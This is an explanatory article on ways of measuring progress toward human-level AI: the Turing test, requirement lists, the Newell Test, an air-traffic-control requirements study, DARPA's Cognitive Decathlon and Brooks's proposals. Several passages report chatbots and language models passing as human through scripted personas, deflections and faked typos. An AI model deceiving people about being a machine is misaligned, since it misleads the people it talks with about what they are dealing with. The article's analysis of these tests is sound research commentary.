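# Tracking progress toward human-level AI with separate tests for separate requirements

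## From one grand test to a list of requirements

Researchers have measured progress toward human-level AI by comparing machines with people in two ways. Some set a single demanding test and count any system that passes as human-level. Others list what a human-level system would have to do, test each item separately, and compare the results with those of people. The best-known single test is the one the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Since the early 2000s, a growing number of researchers have preferred lists. Their usual target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary, and many writers use the term interchangeably with human-level AI.

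### The imitation game and its critics

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator in one room sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most later readers simplified the game so that the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

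Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The imaginary machine takes thirty seconds to do the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Turing forecast that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes, but his criterion was the comparison with the man.

The Turing test requires deception, since a machine that answers every question truthfully loses as soon as the interrogator asks what it is. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford described a program that won the Loebner competition, an annual contest based on the test. The program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced to correct it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford concluded that builders who pursued the test would end up making "an artificial con artist".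 The best-known case came in 2014, when the chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a sarcastic 13-year-old from Odessa and fooled about a third of its judges. The psychologist Gary Marcus recounted in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* that when a computer scientist asked the bot how many legs a camel has, it replied "Something between 2 and 4" and changed the subject.

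A conversation test also misses much of human ability. Doug Lenat, who ran the AI company Cycorp, complained in Nautilus' *Goodbye, Turing Test; Bring on the Turing Decathlon* that the test covers "one narrow sliver of human intelligence". Turing deliberately restricted the game to typing to separate intellectual from physical capacities, and argued that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. His argument works for fields people can talk about, but less well for seeing or handling objects, because a program can describe how to assemble a bookcase without being able to find the right screw. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, noted that critics who think the test misguided tend, paradoxically, to ask for something even broader and harder.

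The judges are another weak point. A machine passes when they fail to find a difference between it and a person, and Hayes and Ford pointed out that psychology students learn early never to design an experiment around finding no difference. A pass may mean that the machine is good, or only that nobody asked a question that would have exposed it. Judges' ideas of what is human also change. Some Loebner judges mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

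The last objection is that the test measures partial progress poorly. A man who gave himself away in a tenth of his answers would lose nearly every round, so the game hardly separates a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The share of rounds a machine wins does give some measure of progress, but a developer cannot learn from it which ability is missing. After a 2008 workshop at the University of Michigan, Laird, Wray and colleagues reported in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* that no major project aiming at human-level AI used the test to evaluate its work.

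### What happened when machines passed

Language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of text, have since passed versions of the test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the most careful trials. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they began with a simpler game in which each interrogator talked to one partner for five minutes. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time.

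The three-party game is harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports two such trials, one with 126 students and one with 158 paid online participants. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) adds a longer trial and notes that in other researchers' three-party tests, interrogators had spotted older language models more than 90% of the time. Participants in the two shorter trials played 1,023 games in total. Interrogators chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators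 guessing at random would pick the machine as the person 50% of the time.

| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

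Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person nearly three times in four, but this did not settle whether AI had reached human level. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success without adding to what the model knew. Students were harder to fool than online participants, choosing LLaMa with its persona 45% of the time, compared with 65% for the online group. Without a persona, GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, did no better than a program from the 1960s, although the two are not equally able. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human.

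Jones and Bergen read the test as a measure of humanlikeness, specifically how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. They did not think the machines had won by tricks alone, since a machine that passes has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. They also defended the use of a live interrogator, which most of the test's replacements lack. An interrogator can follow up on a weak answer, whereas a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) may reward a system that has memorised similar items.

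### Requirements and checks

Hayes and Ford compared the pursuit of the Turing test to early attempts at flight, when inventors put beaks and feathers on their machines. Progress came once builders stopped copying birds. The equivalent in AI is to ask what a system must be able to do, without requiring that it work the way a human does. Laird and colleagues took this view, describing the goal as the full range of human cognitive capabilities, with no need to match human reaction times or errors. They held that evaluation should begin with a clear definition of the goal and, if possible, the requirements for reaching it.

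A requirement here is something a system must be able to do to count as human-level, stated precisely enough for someone to check. Engineers write requirements like this for ordinary products. An electric kettle might have to bring a litre of water from 20°C to the boil in under four minutes, switch itself off within ten seconds of boiling, and have a handle that stays below 45°C. Each of these can be tested separately, whereas "it should be a good kettle" is too vague to test. A kettle that boils in two minutes but burns the user's hand still fails the handle requirement, however fast it is. Because a requirement counts as met only when the kettle passes its test, the designers can see partway through development which requirements remain.

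This method can miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. A kettle can pass every check and still scald someone if the list doesn't say that the lid must stay on while the user pours. Kettle makers rarely have this problem, because they know what a kettle is for and have seen many fail. Nobody has a comparable specification of a person. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, adopted a list of requirements for AGI but warned that every research camp would probably write a slightly different one.

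### Tasks, abilities and jobs

Writers of such lists also have to decide whether to list tasks, abilities or jobs. For a conference organiser, finding a room for forty people on a given date within a given budget is a task, one concrete thing that a tester can ask a system to do. Planning is an ability, a general capacity that this task and thousands of others draw on. Meeting and convention planner is a job, a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do, many of which nobody has written down.

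The choice between testing tasks, abilities or jobs affects how much a result can prove. Tasks are the easiest to check, but success at one may not carry over to another. A score for an ability should carry over, provided the test really measures that ability. Jobs matter most to people outside the laboratory but are the hardest to test. David Dorsey, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, called this a question of "levels of analysis", because descriptions of both human capabilities and AI change meaning as they move from the abstract to the concrete.

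A test suite is a set of benchmarks that together cover a list of requirements. For example, *I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016) proposes a suite built around abilities, a decathlon of events in areas such as planning and image understanding.

The job-based goal comes from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, who proposed an "employment test" in 2005. To pass it, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* reproduces the passage along with Nilsson's sample of jobs from an American employment listing, which includes paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer, home health aide, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. His answer was that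 humans do all of them, so human-level AI should be able to do them too. In lecture slides, Nilsson presented the employment test beside Turing's as another way to find out whether a computer is intelligent.

The proposal deals with most of the objections to the imitation game. A machine cannot do a roofer's helper's job by bluffing, the list of occupations covers much more than language, and the fraction that machines can perform can rise gradually. But Nilsson wanted a general system that could learn and be taught any of the occupations, and the fraction would be the same for a thousand special-purpose machines as for one such system. Someone also has to judge what counts as performing a job "acceptably" and decide whether geographers should count as much as shop assistants, who are far more numerous.

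After the Goostman affair, a group of AI researchers tried to build a suite of tests around tasks. Marcus had suggested replacing Turing's test with a comprehension challenge, in which a program would watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it. Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, offered to help, and the two brought in the roboticist Manuela Veloso. At first they looked for a single replacement. According to Scientific American, they soon gave that up, reasoning that intelligence, like athletic prowess, has no single test. Marcus added in Vice's *Forget the Turing Test* that they didn't want a single number, like an IQ score.

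In January 2015 some fifty researchers met in Austin, Texas, and settled on a competition with several events. Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016), in *Beyond the Turing Test*, called it the Turing Championships. The leading proposals were:

- the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a system works out what a pronoun refers to. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen, but if one changes "feared" to "advocated" it means the demonstrators;
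- a comprehension challenge on images, video, audio and text;
- the standardised science exams that schoolchildren take;
- a construction challenge, in which a robot builds something from a pile of parts by following instructions.

The organisers hoped to hold trial competitions by early 2016 and repeat them regularly. "If we don't move fast, it won't happen," Veloso said in Science's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2015). The Winograd contest took place in 2016. Four systems attempted 60 questions, and the best got 58% right, against a pass mark of 90%. The score was low but informative, because it measured one specific skill. However, good schemas are hard to write, so there were few new questions to use.

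Anyone who wants to compare suites like these has to put four questions to each of them.

Nilsson built his list from jobs in an employment listing, while the Austin group drew on its own members' proposals. Other authors start from psychologists' theories of the mind. The source of a list largely determines how much of human ability it covers.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI. "Human level" can mean the level of an average adult, a trained expert or people who signed up online, depending on which group is the standard.

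Nilsson's fraction combines scores, so a strength in one job can offset a failure in another. A profile shows the score on each requirement side by side, so the failure stays visible.

The standard for passing has varied between tests. Press reports said Goostman had passed after it fooled a third of its judges. Jones and Bergen asked that interrogators do no better than chance, and the Winograd organisers wanted nine in ten answers to be correct.

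## Grading a design on paper: the Newell Test and air traffic control

Researchers have graded theories of the mind and AI systems by taking a list of requirements, studying how a design works and judging which requirements it could meet, without setting it any tasks. In much the same way, an engineer can tell that a kettle will not switch itself off if the drawings show no part that reacts to boiling water. Anderson and Lebiere (2003) used a list from psychology in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition*, and Bieger and Thórisson (2018) used a list they derived from air traffic control in *Requirements for General Intelligence*.

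### Newell's twelve criteria

Allen Newell, a founder of AI research who also studied human thinking, complained that psychologists examined the mind in pieces without checking that the pieces would add up to a mind that works. A theory of short-term memory might predict which words on a list people forget, yet imply that people have too little memory to follow a story. In 1980 and again in 1990, Newell published a list of thirteen criteria that a full account of the mind would have to satisfy, with less than two pages of explanation each time. Anderson and Lebiere, of Carnegie Mellon University, reduced the lists to twelve criteria and proposed a rough way to grade a theory on each one. Newell applied these requirements to theories of the human mind, not to machines.

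Anderson and Lebiere graded two theories that exist as working computer models. Classical connectionism is the approach behind the neural networks of the 1980s, which learn when a procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between simple units. ACT-R, Anderson's own theory, represents knowledge as facts and if-then rules. Each fact and rule has numbers that reflect its past use and help determine which one the system uses next.

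| Criterion | What it means | Classical connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flexible behaviour | Learn almost any mental task, with occasional slips | Mixed | Better |
| 2. Real time | Respond and learn as quickly as people do | Worse | Best |
| 3. Adaptive behaviour | Act in ways that serve its needs | Better | Better |
| 4. Vast knowledge | Find the right item quickly in an enormous store | Worse | Mixed |
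| 5. Robustness | Cope with errors, surprises and a changing world | Mixed | Better |
| 6. Combining knowledge | Draw inferences and analogies from separate pieces of knowledge | Worse | Mixed |
| 7. Natural language | Use language, for example to answer questions on a passage | Better | Worse |
| 8. Self-awareness | Have a sense of self and monitor its own thinking | Worse | Worse |
| 9. Learning | Acquire facts, memories of events, skills and habits | Better | Better |
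| 10. Development | Gain abilities over time, as a growing child does | Better | Worse |
| 11. Evolution | Have a plausible evolutionary origin | Worst | Worst |
| 12. Brain | Run on the machinery of the brain | Best | Worse |

The grades rank a theory's performance on each criterion only against its performance on the others. Every theory must receive one Best, four Betters, two Mixeds, four Worses and one Worst. Anderson and Lebiere had first given letter grades to ACT-R alone. Reviewers persuaded them to grade connectionism as well, and since it made little sense to grade their own theory against another, they switched to a ranking. The table therefore shows that learning is among the stronger points of each theory, but not which theory accounts for it better.

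Adding up the grades isn't useful either, because every theory would get the same total. In 1992 the AI researcher Steven Vere proposed a "Cognitive Decathlon" in which systems would compete for a cumulative score, and Anderson and Lebiere thought their criteria could serve as its events. Their own scale gives only a profile of grades and has no pass mark.

ACT-R earned its grade of Best for speed because every step in an ACT-R model takes a stated amount of time, so the model predicts how long a person will need for a task. For example, ACT-R needs at least a tenth of a second to press a button in response to something it sees. Undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon had built ACT-R models that predicted people's response times without adjusting any numbers to fit the data. Connectionist models had no stated time for each step. Researchers often converted a network's activity into seconds with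 a more or less arbitrary formula, and the number of training rounds a network needed bore little relation to how fast people learn.

Connectionism was stronger on language. Its researchers had built many models of how people learn word forms and interpret sentences, whereas ACT-R covered only fragments of language. But Anderson and Lebiere wrote that connectionist models were "hardly ready to take the SAT", the American college entrance exam, so a grade of Better could still be far below human level.

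They could find no satisfactory measure for development and evolution, the weakest part of the scheme, and they admitted that their grades there were largely subjective.

### What the critics said

The journal printed the article with two dozen commentaries by other researchers. In one of them, the psychologist Sylvain Sirois argued that some criteria favoured one school. Criterion 6 began as Newell's requirement that the mind use symbols and abstractions, an idea that builders of rule-based systems accept and many connectionists dispute. Anderson and Lebiere had rewritten it as the ability to combine knowledge to remove that bias, but Sirois thought it still favoured the symbolic side. Connectionism's grade on this criterion is among its weaker ones in the table. That is equally consistent with Sirois's complaint and with Anderson and Lebiere's view that the networks of the time were poor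 at combining knowledge.

A design's grade on the self-awareness criterion can depend on how consciousness is defined. Yingrui Yang and Selmer Bringsjord objected that Anderson and Lebiere's interpretation of consciousness left out felt experience, such as the taste of chocolate ice cream. ACT-R received a Worse on this criterion in 2003, but in a 2007 passage reproduced in University at Buffalo's *Anderson & Lebiere (2003) quotes* (2009), Anderson was "willing to declare ACT-R conscious". He had come to think that consciousness is simply the ability to access and reflect on the information that the mind's separate modules share, which ACT-R models have by design.

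Other critics thought the test's criteria were incomplete. Petros Gelepithis objected that they left out emotion, creativity and social life, and pointed out that Newell's own 1990 list had included living in a social community. David Spurrett wanted a criterion for having a body and making use of one's surroundings.

Niels Taatgen, who had built ACT-R models himself, raised a more basic problem. A theory of the mind can fail to allow for something people do, or it can allow for things people never do. He argued that the Newell Test catches mainly the first kind of failure, so a theory gains by accounting for more behaviour and loses little by making false predictions. Someone could program a general-purpose computer to imitate any behaviour, and it would cover a great deal without explaining any of it.

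Taatgen's remedy was to state, for each criterion, what a theory must rule out. His example was an ACT-R model of how children learn the English past tense. The model implies that no language could have regular forms for its common verbs and irregular forms for its rare ones. Ruling things out matters a great deal for a theory of human psychology, but less for measuring AI, because a machine doesn't fall short of human level by doing things no person does.

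Claire O'Loughlin and Annette Karmiloff-Smith questioned whether connectionism could be graded, because they saw it as a set of tools for modeling rival theories, including theories that disagree about how much knowledge is inborn. James McClelland, a leading connectionist, and his colleagues accepted that their work rested on common principles that could be evaluated, but they preferred to study a few areas closely before covering all of them roughly. Several commentators complained that Anderson and Lebiere had picked too narrow a version of connectionism, and some graded their own systems. Paul Verschure gave his robot-control design a Best on three criteria, although the scale allows only one Best.

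Anderson and Lebiere replied that many readers had mistaken the purpose of the test. They had meant the ranking to show where each theory needed work, not to compare the two theories or declare either a success or a failure. They wrote that it "forces a humbleness and self-criticism that the field could use". They recommended Taatgen's additions and agreed that emotion and social behaviour deserved a place. They also conceded that classical connectionism was too restrictive, but thought that a looser definition could have accounted for anything. In a final list, they wrote, accuracy in predicting experimental results should come first and might carry half the weight. Their reply answers most of the objections, but a list of each theory's relative weaknesses does not show how far either one is from a human mind.

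### Requirements from a real job

Bieger and Thórisson began by establishing what the system has to do before designing it, as software engineers ordinarily do. This is hard for AGI because researchers disagree about what the term means. They surveyed many earlier lists of requirements, including the twelve that John Laird and Robert Wray published in 2010, and found that most of the lists rested on researchers' intuitions. They also worried that once a test becomes a target, developers build systems specialised to pass it. So they chose a job that people already do and worked out what a machine would need in order to do it.

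The job was arrival control, in which an air traffic controller manages the flow of incoming aircraft and keeps them at least a minimum distance apart. Controllers make many decisions under time pressure, with hundreds of lives at stake, and new directives can change the rules from one day to the next. Air traffic services are reluctant to disrupt working methods that have proved safe. An AI system would have to work beside a human controller, taking over one subtask at a time and learning others as it went.

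Their argument for applying the results to AGI is short. An AI that can learn anything a person can learn must be able to learn arrival control, since people do. Whatever arrival control requires, such an AI must therefore have. This gave Bieger and Thórisson a minimum list without their having to settle the definition of AGI. They sorted nineteen requirements into four groups:

- ways of learning. The system should learn from examples with known answers, from data without answers, from rewards, and from teaching, such as watching a controller at work;
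- cumulative learning. It should learn many tasks, take in experience as it arrives, keep learning for as long as it is in service, and manage with few examples. Old knowledge should help it learn new things, and new learning should not erase the old;
- flexibility. It should cope with unfamiliar situations, call a human when it is out of its depth, adjust when someone tells it that the minimum distance has changed, and handle a varying number of aircraft. It should also manage its time, take on new functions through training alone, and let the user switch off individual subtasks;
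- understanding of decisions. People should be able to read what the system has learned, trace how it reached a decision, and verify its parts.

Bieger and Thórisson then examined eight approaches to AI. They took a representative design for each and marked every requirement as met with little or no change, reachable with some effort, or unmet. They judged that neural networks, including the deep networks behind most recent advances in AI, failed virtually every requirement. These networks had to go over large datasets many times, and they forgot one task when they learned the next. Nobody could interpret their internal activity or adapt just one part of what they had learned.

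Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards that may come late, had similar problems. Decision trees, which classify cases by a series of questions, were easy for people to understand but had a limited ability to build up knowledge. Inductive programming, which infers small programs from examples, also gave readable results, but a programmer usually had to write much of the program first.

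Two designs, both built with general intelligence in mind, did well throughout. NARS, short for Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, reasons on the assumption that it will never have enough knowledge or computing resources. AERA, short for Auto-catalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, builds many tiny models of cause and effect and chains them together to make decisions. Only these two fully met the requirements for learning from teaching and for learning several tasks, while the other six approaches got the middle mark on both. Thórisson had helped to build AERA, so here too one of the graders was scoring his own design.

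### Necessary and sufficient requirements

A requirement is necessary if nothing can succeed without meeting it. A set of requirements is sufficient if anything that meets them all will succeed. An electric kettle needs a heating element, but so does a toaster, so a drawing that includes one may not be of a kettle. Bieger and Thórisson claimed only that their requirements were necessary, and said that a true AGI would need more.

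If arrival control really depends on a requirement, a design that cannot meet that requirement cannot be AGI. But a design that meets all nineteen requirements might still be no good at comforting a patient or judging whether a joke will offend, because arrival control calls for neither. It might not even be able to do arrival control. NARS had never done the job, but according to the paper it met every requirement or could be adapted to do so. The paper also estimated that a graduate student would need about a year, with expert help, to understand NARS well enough to produce a version for the project.

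The argument from a missing requirement works only if the requirement is necessary. One way to check is to ask whether human controllers meet it. They keep learning throughout their careers, adjust at once when told that the minimum distance has changed, and ask for help when they are unsure. But nobody can read a controller's skills as a set of written rules, or inspect the part of the brain that spaces out aircraft and prove it free of errors. Human controllers would fail at least two of the three requirements for understandable decisions, yet they do the job with few or no crashes.

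Bieger and Thórisson noted that people earn trust by means other than readable decisions, such as certification, retraining, limits on working hours and colleagues who notice when something is wrong. Readable decisions may be a condition for letting a machine into the control room, but a machine could lack them and still match a person. The case for requiring cumulative learning is stronger, because a controller who forgot old procedures while learning new ones could not keep the job.

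### What is lost when nobody runs the system

A design can be graded on paper before the system is built, when it is easiest to change, and the grading can reveal a gap that a test of finished skills would miss, such as an inability to keep learning. But a mark on paper shows at most that a mechanism is present, not how well it works. Bieger and Thórisson gave neural networks and decision trees the same mark for learning from examples, even though they credited networks with great strides in perception, language and games.

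The Newell Test has the same difficulty, because Anderson and Lebiere drew on what published models had done and ran no new tests. ACT-R's method of finding the right fact should work in a very large memory, but nobody had built a model with anything like a person's store of knowledge. The one large attempt held more than 400,000 items from a dictionary-like database, and it still awaited analysis. Without running such a system on tasks, a grader can't compare it with a human baseline and can only estimate whether it would reach one.

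The problem is worse for systems that acquire most of their abilities in training, because those abilities do not appear in the design. In 2018 Bieger and Thórisson wrote that learning a task from a single example was out of the question for neural networks. Today's language models are neural networks, and people routinely get them to do a new task by putting one or two examples in the instructions. The 2018 claim still holds in one respect, because following an example this way does not change the model's connections, so the model will need to see the example again next time.

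Whether that counts as learning is part of a dispute over Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's choices better than models designed for the individual experiments, and its makers said it was the first model to satisfy most of Newell's criteria. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) went through all twelve in *Not Even Wrong* and disagreed. The group, which includes Lebiere, sees designs such as ACT-R as the proper route to a unified theory of the mind.

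Orr and colleagues graded Centaur twice, once for the underlying network design and once for the finished model. The design got a yes on five criteria: flexible behaviour, vast knowledge, robustness, language and learning. The finished model lost the yes on flexible behaviour and learning because its training had ended and its knowledge was fixed. It kept the yes on robustness, but Orr and colleagues warned that nobody had evidence for this independent of the training data. The two teams had applied the same criteria to the same system and reached opposite conclusions.

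Some of this disagreement is about what the criteria mean, and no experiment would settle that. The question about learning is easier to test. An experimenter could teach Centaur a task it has never seen, correct its mistakes, give it the same task in a new session the next day, and compare its results with those of people taught and tested the same way.

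## DARPA's Cognitive Decathlon and the two-year-old as a target

Anderson and Lebiere graded designs without running them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, planned to test working systems. Its Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) programme began in 2005 with about a year of design work, after which teams would build the systems. Shane Mueller, a psychologist at the research firm Klein Associates, wrote the test plan with colleagues. They called it the Cognitive Decathlon and set the level of a two-year-old child as the target for a machine.

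### What the programme wanted

DARPA hoped that recent findings about the brain would lead to software that learns from experience and adapts as people do. Randall O'Reilly, whose team at the University of Colorado modelled parts of the brain, said in Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience* that the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem". David Gunning, the programme's manager, had a more modest aim. He wanted systems that would be highly skilled at particular applications and could use what they learned there in similar situations.

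DARPA also wanted a contest to match its Grand Challenge, a successful race for driverless vehicles. According to Simpson and Twardy's *Refining the Cognitive Decathlon* (2008), the research organisation MITRE reviewed earlier proposals for DARPA and drew up criteria. A good challenge had to be simple to measure, require several abilities at once and show which ones a system lacked. It also had to be impossible to win with tricks or computing power alone.

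### A Turing test with three settings

In *Is the Turing Test Still Relevant?* (2008), Mueller thought that a more general version of Turing's test could still be useful. Its tester has to decide whose behaviour the machine must match, how closely, and in what domain. Mueller listed five options for each decision and took the domains from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

| Target | Closeness of match | Domain |
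|---|---|---|
| Lower animals | Competence: the machine can do what the target does | One specific task |
| Mammals | Domination: it does better than the target | All conversation |
| Children | Resemblance: it shows the same broad patterns, including typical errors | All perception and movement, along with conversation |
| Typical adults | Verisimilitude: nobody can tell its results from the target's | Internal structure and function as well |
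| Human experts | Distributional: its results vary as widely as those of the target population | Physical structure as well |

The columns are independent, so a tester picks one entry from each. Turing's own game combines typical adults, verisimilitude and conversation.

Suppose a machine and some volunteers each have to visit ten lights in a room. The machine is competent if it reaches every light, and it dominates the volunteers if it takes shorter routes than they do. It resembles them if its routes are slightly too long in the same way theirs are. It achieves verisimilitude if an analyst given all the routes mixed together cannot pick out the machine's. At the distributional level, the machine's routes vary over many attempts as routes vary across a sample of people.

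The scale ranks resemblance above domination because it measures likeness to humans rather than ability. Mueller gave three reasons for wanting likeness. A simulated opponent in military training should make human mistakes, a model that predicts what people will do has to make mistakes where they do, and a pattern of errors can show whether a machine is organised like a brain. Competence is enough for measuring whether a machine can do what people can.

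The decathlon covered perception and movement as well as language, which made it harder than Turing's game. Mueller compensated by making the target a typical two-year-old and by requiring agents only to be competent at first, and to resemble the child later. He wanted a single agent to pass within five years, using available technology. Another BICA team, at the University of Maryland, had also chosen to imitate a child, and according to Route Fifty's *No robot left behind?* (2007) it therefore did not concentrate on giving its agent a large store of knowledge at the start.

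### From developmental norms to test items

Mueller used the Hawaii Early Learning Profile, one of the lists psychologists have for assessing what young children can typically do at each age. At 24 months, a typical child names pictures, says at least 50 words and makes sentences of two or three words. The child can also match identical objects, find hidden ones, build towers, walk down stairs and imitate movements of one or both hands. The decathlon has 23 tests in six categories, and many correspond closely to items on that list.

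| Category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Vision | Say whether two objects are the same; judge size at different distances; match rotated objects; recognise events |
| Search and navigation | Spot a target; walk to it around obstacles; plan a route to several targets; search hiding places; learn where a target is likely to be |
| Manual control and learning | Copy hand movements; handle objects with one hand; handle them with two; operate a device after a demonstration; achieve a demonstrated goal without seeing the controls used |
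| Knowledge | Remember which objects appeared together in a room; learn categories from examples |
| Language and concepts | Learn nouns; adjectives; prepositions; verbs; verbs that relate two things, such as "chase" |
| Simple motor control | Move the eyes; make aimed hand movements |

In the rotation test, an agent with a robotic or simulated body sees two objects, each made of two or more connected parts, and has to say whether they are the same. Objects count as different if they differ in colour, weight, size or the arrangement of their parts, but not if they differ only in position or viewing angle. The tester turns one of two identical objects around two perpendicular axes, so that it may be both upside down and facing away. The agent can pass by turning the object in its hand or by working out how it would look if turned. A program that only compared the two images would call every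 rotated pair different.

The route test uses the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest path through a set of points. The tester says "Find the targets", and the agent must visit every light in the room. Each light goes out after a visit, so the agent does not have to remember where it has been. There are more than 3.6 million possible orders for visiting ten lights and about 1.3 trillion for fifteen, so checking every order soon becomes impractical. People find paths only about 5% longer than the shortest, and the time they need rises roughly in proportion to the number of points.

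Mueller would have scored the agent mainly on reaching all the lights and secondarily on whether its paths and times followed the human pattern. The secondary score matters for understanding how the agent works, but a good path alone is weak evidence of that, because programs that settle for a good route instead of the best one are also fast.

The human baseline is less clear than the choice of a two-year-old suggests. Mueller gave the 5% figure for people in general, with no separate figure for toddlers. He modelled the test of learning where a target is likely to be on a gambling task that psychologists had used with brain-damaged patients, not one designed for toddlers. He planned to rely on published findings about adults and children and to run new experiments where necessary. Researchers would have had to test two-year-olds on these events before they could say that an agent had matched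 one.

### Small tests and large ones

The decathlon was the middle layer of a larger plan. The layer above it consisted of three challenge scenarios, each too complex for a small specialised program. The plan also included biovalidity assessments alongside the decathlon, which compared how a system worked with how the brain works.

The small tests and the scenarios make up for each other's weaknesses. A failed scenario, like a failed Turing test, does not show which ability is missing. The small tests can, and psychologists already have human results for many of them. But a switch system, a set of narrow programs with a selector that picks one for each test, could pass all 23. The scenarios were meant to detect such a system. Mueller wanted one flexible system and thought that tests requiring many abilities at once would push teams to build it. The biovalidity layer reflected BICA's interest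 in the brain and has little to do with whether a machine has reached human level.

Simpson and Twardy compared the 23 tests with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence that divides it into ten broad abilities. They recommended adding tests for five of these: reasoning about new problems, reading and writing, knowledge of numbers, processing speed and reaction time. Two of the gaps exist because the target was a two-year-old, who cannot read or do sums. Tests based on what a toddler can do leave out what people learn later, so an agent that passed them all would still be far from matching an adult.

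Another team in the programme started with adult-level thinking. George Mason University's *An Integrated Self-Aware Cognitive Architecture* (2008) argued that poor vision or clumsy movement should not hide how well an agent thinks. One of its tests is a simple video game in which the player has to reach one of two exits before a guard does. In some rounds, an identical-looking mirror image replaces the guard. It copies the player's every move, so the player can never get ahead of it, but it never blocks the exit. The player has to work out from behaviour alone which one is there. Most undergraduates managed this within 10 to 20 rounds. The game requires hardly any perceptual skill, whereas Mueller's plan tests perception and movement thoroughly but includes little reasoning that an undergraduate would find hard.

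### What became of the plan

Route Fifty reported in August 2007 that BICA's second phase was under way, but Mueller wrote the following spring that the later phases had received no funding and that the decathlon had not yet tested any agent. In a 2010 blog post, *The Cognitive Decathlon*, he confirmed that DARPA had cancelled the programme before his group could put the plan into practice. BICA therefore never produced evidence on whether a machine could match a toddler. By then Mueller had made many of the tests available in PEBL, his software for running psychology experiments. *A Partial Implementation of the BICA Cognitive Decathlon* (2010) concentrates on tasks where people and typical AI programs behave differently.

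### Brooks's two jobs and four ages

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, returned to children as a target in two 2018 essays. The first, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, proposed replacing Turing's test with two jobs. In one, a robot would look after an ageing man at home for ten or twenty years. It would tell a used tissue from a sock on the floor, work out what he means by "the red thing over there", and eventually lift him out of bed. If it noticed that he had wet his pyjamas and he asked it not to tell his children, it would have to decide whether to obey.

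The other job, which needs no body, is that of a planner who would design a hospital's dialysis ward, including its layout, staffing, patient transport and waiting room, and defend the design to an insurer. Brooks added the condition that nobody had ever built a dialysis ward before, so the planner could not copy existing ones.

Nilsson's employment test counts how many jobs machines can do. Brooks examined two jobs closely and gave no score for either. He compared his tests to a PhD, which nobody earns by passing a single multiple-choice test, and said that people would have to challenge and evaluate the systems over many years. That makes the tests hard to cheat, but of little help to anyone who wants to compare two unfinished systems quickly.

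For nearer goals, Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, listed four abilities, each at a different age:

- the object recognition of a two-year-old, who knows an odd-looking chair is a chair and can recognise giraffes for life after seeing one picture;
- the language understanding of a four-year-old, who follows a conversation among several people and knows from gaze and tone who is speaking to whom;
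- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, who can tie shoelaces, use chopsticks and pick up a cat safely;
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old, who knows that someone who did not see a toy being moved will look for it in the old place.

Thirteen years earlier, Brooks was already working towards two of these goals, a six-year-old's dexterity and a toddler's object recognition, according to Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* (2005).

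Unlike Mueller, Brooks did not want anyone to turn the ages into test items. He distinguished performance, which is success at a set task, from competence, the general ability that people usually infer from it. A child who succeeds at a task usually has the general ability too, but a machine often does not. He expected a formal contest to reward teams for exploiting its rules, so he wanted informed people who had spent a long time with both children and the machine to judge whether it had reached a goal.

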